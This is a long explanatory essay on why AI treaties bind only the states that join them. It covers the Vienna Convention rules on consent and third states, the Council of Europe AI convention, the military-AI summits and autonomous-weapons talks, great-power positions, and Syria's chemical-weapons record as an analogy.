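# States outside an AI treaty: why inspection and dispute rules do not reach them, and what has been tried instead

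## Why a treaty binds only the states that join it

An AI treaty is an agreement under international law in which states accept duties or limits on how they develop and use artificial intelligence, and on what they allow companies in their territory to do. It might only set out shared principles, or it might also cap the computing power used to train a single model, open data centres to inspectors and set up a procedure for disputes. It binds only the states that consent to it. If China, Russia, the United States or any other state with a serious AI programme stays outside, that state breaks no treaty obligation, however large its programme grows. Inspectors cannot demand entry to its data centres, and the other states cannot bring it before the treaty's dispute body.

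A state that has not joined a treaty has no obligations under it for others to enforce. This is the non-party gap. It differs from the veto problem, in which a state has joined the treaty and broken it, but one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) blocks the Council's response. People often confuse the two because in both cases the state carries on as before and the others seem unable to stop it. Syria has been in both positions over chemical weapons, and the treaties on nuclear weapons and on the ozone layer also had to deal with states outside them.

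The rules on consent are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, apply and end treaties and has been in force since 1980.

### How a state becomes a party

Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule. A state that votes for the text has not yet promised to follow it. Signature usually comes next. A signature can bind a state immediately if the treaty provides for that, but states sign most large treaties subject to ratification, the formal act by which a signatory takes on the treaty's obligations. Ratification in this sense is a step between governments, typically the deposit of a document with the treaty's official keeper. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention,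 stressed in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that a parliament's approval is a separate domestic step that comes before ratification. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

The last step is entry into force. Most treaties set their own condition for this, such as a number of ratifications. A treaty that sets none enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. A "party" is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", or non-party, whether it left the talks, signed but took no further step, or joined and later withdrew.

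A state can back out shortly before a treaty binds it. Malaysia ratified the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, and would have become a party on 1 June 2019, but it withdrew its ratification in early May. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019) mention this case in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, a study of states' obligations between signing a treaty and joining it.

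A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it owes fairly little. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified owes the same while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. Gragl and Fitzmaurice call the duty "relatively vague". Article 18 contains no test for when a state has breached it, and the consequences of a breach are just as unclear. For example, if a treaty caps training runs and a signatory starts a run well above the cap a week after signing, critics could argue that the run creates the system the cap was meant to prevent. The signatory could answer that a limit on future runs would still serve its purpose after one earlier run.

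A state that has signed a treaty but not joined it can also back out easily. The United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 6 May 2002 that it would not become a party to the Rome Statute, which it had signed. Russia gave similar notice in 2009 about the Energy Charter Treaty, a pact on energy trade and investment, more than fourteen years after signing it. Signing an AI treaty would therefore signal intent and create only a limited legal duty, which the signatory could end with a letter.

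### What a treaty can and cannot do to an outsider

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State" unless that state consents. The International Law Commission called the rule on obligations "one of the bulwarks of the independence and equality of States". If some states could write binding rules for others, the others would no longer be their legal equals. The rule is older than the Convention. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's world court, applied it in 1926, and the jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the Commission in 1960, thought it too self-evident to need much authority. *A Ukrainian Peace Agreement Without Ukraine?*, an EJIL: Talk! analysis of whether Washington and Moscow could redraw Ukraine's borders in a treaty Ukraine had not joined, cites both.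 When the Commission returned to the rule for the 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations, the debate was about its consequences and exceptions, with little dispute over the principle, according to Klimis and Dahin (2025) in *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34*.

The rule also protects the parties. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, distinguishes an outsider's interests from its legal position. If a treaty harms only its interests, the outsider can complain but has no legal means of opposing the treaty. In November 1951 the Soviet Union tried to talk Turkey out of joining the North Atlantic Treaty, as it was free to do, but Turkey could ignore the objection. A government that stayed out of an AI treaty would be in the same position as the Soviet Union if the treaty hurt its technology companies.

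Under Article 35, an outsider can take on a single obligation without joining the treaty, but only if the parties intend the provision to create that obligation and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. The Permanent Court read such acceptance strictly in a dispute between Switzerland and France over the free zones, customs-free areas on their border. Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles treated the old agreements on the zones as out of date. Switzerland was not a party to Versailles, but it acquiesced in the article in a note of 5 May 1919, on conditions that included not agreeing to end the zones. France later argued that Article 435 had abolished them. The Court rejected this because Switzerland was bound only by what it had accepted in its note.

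The Commission regarded such an acceptance as a second agreement, alongside the treaty, between the parties and the outside state. Neither side can then revoke or change the obligation alone, unless they have agreed otherwise. For example, a government unwilling to accept a cap on AI training might still accept, in writing, one clause on reporting serious accidents, and it could not then drop the clause at will.

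A treaty can give rights to non-parties more easily than it can impose obligations on them. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a non-party is presumed to accept a right that the parties intend to give it, such as free passage through a canal, but it must meet the attached conditions when it uses that right. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore offer non-parties access to shared safety research on condition that they meet certain standards. A non-party that declined the offer would have no obligations under the treaty.

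The remaining way to bind outsiders is through customary international law, the rules that bind states because of general practice accepted as law. Under Article 38, a rule first written in a treaty can become custom. The Nuremberg tribunal, for example, held that the rules in the Hague Conventions on land warfare had come to bind states generally. The Commission insisted that in such cases the obligation comes from the custom and the treaty itself still has no effect on outsiders.

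Lawyers disagree about how much recognition a treaty rule needs before it binds outside states as customary law. In its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted recognition by a great many states as enough, provided they included those whose interests the rule specially affects. On a stricter view, the outside state must itself have recognised the rule. Schweisfurth thinks the wording of Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows both readings. He prefers the strict one because the broad one would let states get round Article 34 by giving the rule a different source. The Court has not adopted the strict reading. According to IISD, an environmental policy institute, the Court found in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that customary obligations are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the climate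 treaties. IISD considered this finding especially important because of the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

For AI, the choice between the two views may matter less than it seems. A rule on AI would specially affect the states with the largest AI programmes. If they stay outside the treaty and keep training ever larger models, their conduct is evidence that no general practice exists, so even the broad view gives little help against them. Older customary rules, such as the ban on the use of force, already apply to a non-party's AI programme as they do to anything else it does, but a new numerical limit on training would first have to become customary law. The Marshall Islands made a customary-law argument of this kind at the International Court of Justice against nuclear-armed states, some of them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

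Schweisfurth found nothing in international law that obliges a state to follow a treaty it has not joined just because the treaty is important. Some Soviet jurists had argued that the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bound outsiders because peace depended on them and a few holdouts could defeat their purpose. People who fear catastrophe from AI could make nearly the same argument for an AI treaty. Schweisfurth accepted both premises as policy, but held that they gave states a reason to join, not a legal obligation. Another Soviet jurist, Talalaev, also disagreed with his colleagues.

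A related idea is the "objective regime", a treaty with effects on every state. Judge Arnold McNair described it in 1950 as a new regime that a group of great powers, or a large number of states, creates by treaty, often in a peace settlement, and that over time gains acceptance beyond its parties. Commentators cite Swiss neutrality, the Suez Canal and the Antarctic Treaty as examples. Two of the jurists who led the Commission's work, Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, each proposed an article on the subject. Some members supported including one, but others thought that rights offered to all states, or custom, could explain the examples without a special concept. The Commission left the article out because it judged that states in general were unlikely to accept it.

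Schweisfurth concludes that this eliminated objective regimes as a separate category. EJIL: Talk! treats the question as still open and the concept as plausible. Either way, the concept offers little to an AI treaty, because Waldock's 1964 test required the states with authority over the territory concerned to be parties or at least to have expressly assented. The blog finds that a Russian-American treaty on Ukraine's borders would fail this test because Ukraine has that authority. A treaty that claimed to govern data centres in a non-party's territory would fail for the same reason.

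### Inspectors and courts need consent of their own

Inspectors are foreign officials and need a state's permission to enter its territory. A state can give that permission in advance, through a standing clause in a treaty, or by invitation for a single visit. Joining a treaty does not by itself grant it, because a treaty can forbid an activity without providing for inspection. A duty to admit inspectors is an obligation like any other, so under Article 34 it does not bind a non-party. States can still watch from outside with satellites and other intelligence, but this gives them no right to enter a building or read a server's logs.

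Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which Schweisfurth discusses in a footnote, the control board asks governments that have not joined for estimates of their drug needs. If a non-party becomes an important centre of illicit production, the board may propose consultations. These are only requests and proposals, and the non-party may refuse them. A future AI agency could send similar requests to a non-party about its data centres, and some governments would probably answer, but the agency could not treat silence as a breach.

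International courts also depend on consent. All UN members are parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, but that does not give the Court jurisdiction over them in every case. States *can* accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, as the International Law Commission put it, but many have not. A state may also accept jurisdiction through a clause in a particular treaty, or by agreement for one dispute. An AI treaty without such a clause could bind its parties to strict limits and leave no court able to rule on disputes about them.

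Other tribunals work under the same constraint. Corn Products International, an American company, brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement against Mexico over a tax. Mexico replied that the tax was a lawful response to an earlier breach by the United States. According to the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, the tribunal refused in 2008 to rule on the alleged breach because the United States was not a party to the case. The United States was bound by the trade agreement, but this tribunal had no authority to find that it had broken it.

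### Three questions for any AI programme

It helps to take any state's AI programme through three questions in order:

1. Is there an obligation that covers the programme?
2. Does anyone have the authority to find a breach of it?
3. Can anyone act on that finding?

A state that has not joined the treaty has no obligations under it, so there is no breach for inspectors or a court to find, or for other states to act on. A party that breaks the treaty while protected by a friendly state's veto does have an obligation. Inspectors or a court may even have found the breach, if the party accepted their authority, but the veto blocks action against it.

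| Situation | Obligation? | Authority to find a breach? | Action on the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party that complies | Yes | Yes, so far as it accepted inspection or a court | None needed |
| Party that violates, no protection | Yes | Yes, so far as it accepted inspection or a court | Treaty penalties, countermeasures, Security Council measures |
| Party that violates, protected by a veto | Yes | Perhaps | The Council cannot act; countermeasures by other states remain possible |
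| Non-party | No | No | No breach to act on |

A veto stops the Security Council from acting, but it does not cancel the obligation or make the breach lawful, and states that the breach injures may still respond in their own right. EJIL: Talk! makes a similar distinction about Ukraine, where Russia's veto keeps the Council from acting but does not change Russia's duties.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the UN Security Council can impose measures that bind every UN member, including states outside a given treaty. It did so after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such measures still rest on consent in a sense, since each member accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. But China, Russia and the United States each have a veto, so if one of them were outside an AI treaty, it could block measures that would bind it.

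Another attraction of staying outside a treaty is that a state can still count on the parties to keep the rules, because they owe this to one another. A non-party to an AI treaty could train whatever AI models it liked while its rivals kept to a cap. The International Law Commission noticed this attraction while debating reservations, the statements by which a state joins a treaty but exempts itself from parts of it. The Commission thought that states' failure to join treaties was a greater obstacle to international law than the exemptions its critics worried about.

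### What states may lawfully do to a non-party

When one state breaks its obligations to another, the injured state may respond with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing the other government's assets in breach of an agreement, but that the law permits because they respond to a prior breach. *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission's commentary for the articles on state responsibility it adopted in 2001, sets out the conditions. The injured state must first demand that the other comply, and must offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They must aim to end the breach and obtain reparation, not to punish.

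A state may take countermeasures only in response to a prior breach by the state it targets. The International Court made this the first condition in 1997, in a case between Hungary and Slovakia, and Mexico's defence of its tax failed partly because Mexico could not establish such a breach. A state that wrongly concludes there was a breach "acts at its peril", in the Commission's phrase, and may have to answer for its own unlawful conduct. Countermeasures are therefore unavailable against a non-party whose AI programme breaks no rule outside the treaty. If a party to the treaty froze the non-party's assets in breach of an agreement between them, only the party would have broken the law.

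The law on enforcement is not fully settled even against a state that has broken a treaty. *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, a textbook chapter by White, describes enforcement without force as one of the least developed areas of international law. The Commission's articles regulate measures by injured states. Where other states act on behalf of a common interest, the Commission called the cases "controversial" and the practice "embryonic". If one party to an AI treaty trains a model above an agreed limit and nothing visible goes wrong, lawyers could dispute which other parties it has injured. The drafters could avoid that dispute by stating who may respond to a breach and how, but such a clause would not help against a non-party.

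States can still respond to a non-party with retorsion, which is conduct that is unfriendly but lawful. *Countermeasures* gives as examples limits on diplomatic contact, various embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Retorsion requires no prior breach, no finding of breach and no particular motive. Its only legal limit is that the state using it must not break its own obligations to the target. An embargo on AI chips is therefore retorsion if no agreement obliges the exporter to sell them. If a trade treaty does oblige it to sell, and no exception in that treaty applies, the embargo is a breach. The exporter cannot defend that breach as a countermeasure if the non-party has broken no obligation to it.

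States can also organise such pressure by treaty. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, members had to limit their coffee imports from non-members whenever export quotas were in effect. Schweisfurth points out that this put no obligation on the non-members. They could still grow and sell as much coffee as they liked, and they lost sales only because the members kept their promises to one another. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise promise each other not to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to states outside it. The harm to a non-party would depend on what it could make itself or buy elsewhere.

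## The AI agreements that exist and the states outside them

The first binding international treaty on AI had not entered into force as of late October 2026, so it does not yet bind any state. Most other agreements between governments on AI are declarations that create no legal duties. Still, the record of which states signed each agreement and which did not gives some idea of which great power might refuse a stricter treaty.

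### The Council of Europe convention

The binding treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and states outside Europe can join, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) noted.

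By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Five of the 20 states are not members of the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

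To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a further wait of just over three months, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU has ratified it so far. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from states such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Until the convention takes effect, it has no parties, and the EU and the signatories, including the United States, have only a vague interim duty not to defeat its purpose.

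Even once this convention is in force, a state could ratify it and change very little about how it builds its strongest models. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model and kept it for internal use could argue that most of its work fell under the research exclusion.

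The convention's rules are looser for private companies than for public authorities. A party must apply the convention's principles to its own authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three such declarations. The EU will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the principles directly to private actors, and Ukraine chose other measures. If the United States ratified the convention, it could make the same choice as Ukraine, and nearly all the leading American AI developers are private companies.

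The convention creates obligations but gives no outside body the power to send inspectors into a laboratory or rule that a government has broken them. Each party sets up its own domestic oversight and reports on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. A Conference of the Parties meets to exchange information, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disagreements. Article 29 requires parties in a dispute to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so neither can take the other to court unless both agree.

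### Declining to join and not being invited

China and Russia have not signed the convention, but neither has had the chance to. Only members of the Council of Europe, the EU, and the eleven non-member states that took part in the drafting may sign, and China was not one of those eleven.

Russia would once have qualified as a member, but the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, shortly before the drafting committee first met. Russia also ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022 (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022).

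Any other state needs an invitation. Under Article 31, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can invite a non-member that took no part in the drafting, but only after the convention has entered into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties. Any single party can therefore keep a state out. If the United States ratified, it could block an invitation to China, and Ukraine could do the same to Russia.

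Several states have held back so far. Argentina, Australia and Mexico helped to draft the convention and may sign it at any time. Serbia and Türkiye, which are members of the Council of Europe, may do the same. None of the five appears on the Dutch list.

The reason for a state's absence makes no difference in law, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to bring that state in. A government that has declined might respond to better terms or to pressure. One that has not been invited cannot join until other governments change their minds, and in the meantime it can fairly say that it had no part in writing the rules. China has not been invited, so nobody knows whether it would accept. A convention on democracy and the rule of law, drafted mostly by European governments, is an odd fit for Beijing, and some parties would probably not want China in.

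### The military AI summits

The convention leaves out military AI, which has its own series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not.

The declaration set out mild principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. Others were uneasy because this text was more concrete than the earlier ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict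 themselves while their adversaries go ahead. That concern would be stronger with a binding treaty.

The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the "blueprint for action" but China did not, and by 2026 neither would endorse the summit's outcome. Russia was absent from the first two summits. The Dutch hosts did not invite it in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, so its absence that year, like its absence from the Council of Europe convention, is little evidence of what position it would have taken.

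None of these texts is legally binding. A state that endorsed the A Coruña declaration and then ignored it would break no legal obligation, and it does not owe even the limited duty that comes with signing a treaty. Staying out therefore did not change the legal position of the United States or China. They did avoid making a promise that others could have cited against them, and they signalled that they did not want even a voluntary text of this kind. That signal is useful evidence about a future treaty, although a government may refuse a declaration because of a quarrel with its hosts and still sign a treaty that serves its interests.

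### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have come closest to negotiating binding rules on military AI in their talks on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. These talks have run for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it regulates.

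Support for action on lethal autonomous weapons is very broad in principle. The UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and no state has a veto, has passed resolutions on them by huge margins. These resolutions do not bind states, but the recorded votes roughly show where governments stand. The 2024 figures come from the United Nations and from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which lists the abstainers. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

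| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command and control, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |

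The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons encouraged the CCW's parties to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It did not itself call for a ban, which helps to explain the size of the majority. The more demanding nuclear resolution called for human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. France and the United Kingdom joined the United States and Russia in voting against it. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against it.

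Unlike the General Assembly, the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that every other state accepts. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, criticised this rule in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) and named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that had repeatedly used it to block negotiations. It did not name China. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban might cover few that anyone plans to build.

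Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons hoped for a breakthrough at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, because these conferences happen only every five years. In August the UN and the Red Cross jointly urged states to begin negotiating there. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were already arguing that existing law was enough. At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and held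 that the laws of war already govern these weapons.

Supporters of a treaty on AI weapons lost most of what they had asked for over five days of talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the talks in detail from the supporters' side. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone in the room seemed able to explain the term.

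The supporters then gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. Both were gone by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

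A group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", JURIST reports, and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the result. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, a diplomat who took part said that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol remained possible.

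It is not quite clear how much the United States is to blame. JURIST attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and Løvold describes both as gradually weakening the text. But all the objections Løvold reports from the last night came from Russia, and Reuters says Russian opposition weakened the outcome. Under a consensus rule, one objector can block agreement, so a second government that dislikes the text can let the first take the criticism. The final hours are therefore weak evidence of whether the United States would have accepted a mandate if Russia had given way.

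### A consensus text or a treaty among the willing

A large majority of states that wants rules can stay in a consensus forum, where a hold-out can block or weaken the text. It can also write a treaty without the hold-out, but the treaty would not bind that state.

The voting rule mattered in Geneva. Under the Vienna Convention's default two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough even if all 128 CCW parties had taken part. Campaigners counted 98 states as open to negotiating, though some may be outside the CCW, and a state that is open to negotiating has not promised to vote for the result. Even so, supporters were probably near the number needed under the default rule, but under consensus they could not get even the word "negotiate" accepted.

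Blocking a text in this way goes further than a Security Council veto, because the rule never comes into existence and so no one can breach it.

Even when a CCW protocol is adopted by consensus, it binds only the states that separately consent to it. Russia could bargain for two years over the wording of a protocol, allow a weak version through, and then not join it. The argument for tolerating this is that a government is more likely to accept a text it helped shape, and that a rule on weapons is worth more if the states with the most weapons follow it. This is reasonable, but it assumes the hold-out is bargaining in good faith. If the hold-out only wants delay, every concession weakens the rules for the willing states and gains them nothing in return.

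The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, any state can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the CCW may attend. Russia could not prevent these talks, but it might still be able to block the result, because Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

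The alternative is to negotiate outside the CCW, which Løvold concludes states serious about the issue will now have to do. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and nuclear weapons have already negotiated treaties outside the consensus forums. The nuclear ban had 95 signatories and 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations, none of them nuclear-armed. The mine ban is much older and has more parties, but China, Russia and the United States have never joined. Russia cast the only vote against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution supporting the mine ban, when several countries were planning to leave the treaty.

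A treaty that binds only willing states achieves more when many states engage in the activity it regulates. Many armies used landmines, so a ban removed a great many mines even without the largest powers. The most advanced AI models come from companies in two countries, the United States and China. A cap on training that neither country accepted would constrain mostly states nowhere near the cap. It might still set a standard or provide a text for a later government to accept, but it would not limit the programmes that caused the worry.

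### Where Washington, Beijing and Moscow stand

American policy has changed the most. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one a year later. The 2025 resolution asked for little more than a three-day exchange of views in 2026, but the American delegation objected that it could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare links the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI and to technology executives who see even mild international controls as a threat.

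The United States had already refused, in February 2025, to sign the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris, which China did sign. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That objection is broader than any particular clause. A recent draft ban on superintelligence proposes a treaty with an international inspectorate, which is close to the kind of control Kratsios rejected.

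Yet Washington has been willing to talk to Beijing directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and statements on AI guardrails followed in Shenzhen in November. The channel lets either government warn or question the other, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not cap training or provide for inspections of data centres. The agreement suggests that the United States objects mainly to global institutions. It might accept a bargain with China where it would reject a UN treaty, even while it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Such a bargain would still leave out Russia and every other state.

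China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It prefers the UN as a forum because it can count on many developing countries there. But it has been more cautious than its proposals suggest. It abstained in two votes on autonomous weapons and declined to endorse the declarations in Seoul and A Coruña. A government can offer to host an organisation for cooperation and still refuse to let foreign inspectors count its chips. None of these positions shows whether China would accept verified limits on its own strongest models, and it may not have decided.

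Russia has the most consistent record of opposition on military AI. It voted against all four resolutions in the table, and in Geneva it rejected even the word "negotiate". But it is willing to work through the UN on civilian AI. On 25 November 2026, four days after the weapons talks ended, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development and address support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

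The United States voted against the draft, but so did several governments that generally favour AI rules. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The 57 votes against are therefore a poor measure of opposition to AI governance. Russia's sponsorship is also poor evidence that it would accept limits, since the draft would not constrain its own programme.

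Drafters of an AI treaty cannot know in advance which great powers will stay outside it. The United States under its present government would probably not join a UN treaty with strong institutions, though American policy reversed within a year and could reverse again. An agreement among American allies might never invite China or Russia. Russia would be the most likely to refuse a treaty that touched military systems, and all three could refuse one that required inspections. Which state stays out matters because measures that work against Russia, which buys most of its advanced chips abroad, may do little against the United States, whose companies design them.

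## Syria and the chemical weapons ban: first a non-party, then a violator protected by a veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Syria became a party on 14 October 2013. Until then, it held a large arsenal of nerve agents and mustard gas without violating the Convention. Afterwards it hid part of the arsenal and kept using chemical weapons, while Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect it. The same government stayed in power for eleven years after joining, so the case shows fairly well how much joining a treaty changes.

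### A stockpile outside the treaty

Syria had never signed the Convention, according to *Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a September 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. It therefore did not have even the limited duty that comes with signing. American assessments attributed the programme to Syria's fear of Israel, and the Syrian government said it would join the Convention only once the Middle East had become a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

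Until Syria joined the Convention, it did not have to declare its chemical weapons or accept inspections. A state that joins must list its chemical weapons and the plants that produced them within 30 days. OPCW inspectors check the list on site and watch the destruction, and they also visit ordinary factories that handle chemicals with weapons uses. If one party suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The suspected state may shield unrelated secrets, but it cannot refuse the inspection. Only the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 parties, can stop it, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

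The Convention does forbid its parties to supply non-parties with the chemicals on its two strictest lists. Syria still depended on foreign suppliers for the ingredients of its weapons, and the Congressional Research Service reported that Syria was trying to buy these ingredients through front companies in third countries. These trade limits probably made the programme slower and more expensive, but they did not stop it.

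While Syria was outside the chemical weapons ban, it could legally own sarin but not use it. In 1968 it had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or storage. The OPCW understood this as a promise not to use them against any state, which leaves some doubt about whether the Protocol covers a government that gasses people in its own territory during a civil war. Customary international law also covers that case. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called the August 2013 attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus a war crime and a grave violation of both the Protocol and customary law.

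### How investigators got into a non-party

Because using chemical weapons was already unlawful, the UN had a way to investigate it. The General Assembly set up the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the OPCW investigates alleged chemical attacks in states that are parties to the Convention, and the Secretary-General does so in states that are not. Any UN member can report an attack, and the Secretary-General may then send a team. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors, only a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. It also covers only alleged use, so nobody could have invoked it to count Syria's stockpile.

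The Secretary-General could send a team, but Syria still had to let it in. On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government requested an investigation of an attack the day before at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on "armed terrorist groups". France and the United Kingdom asked the UN to look at other places too, and the Secretary-General created a mission on 21 March. According to the mission's final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), an advance team waited in Cyprus from 7 April to 12 May while UN officials wrote to Damascus that the Secretary-General had to consider every credible allegation. The UN and Syria settled the terms only in mid-August. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after the mission was created, for a 14-day visit that could be extended only if both sides agreed.

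Because of the delay, environmental samples from Khan al-Asal would have had almost no value by the time the team could work in Syria, and fighting kept the team away from the site in any case. Its best evidence on another attack, at Saraqeb, came from Turkey, where doctors had tried to save one of the victims. Members of the mission needed only Turkey's permission to observe the autopsy there, and most of the organs sampled showed signs of sarin.

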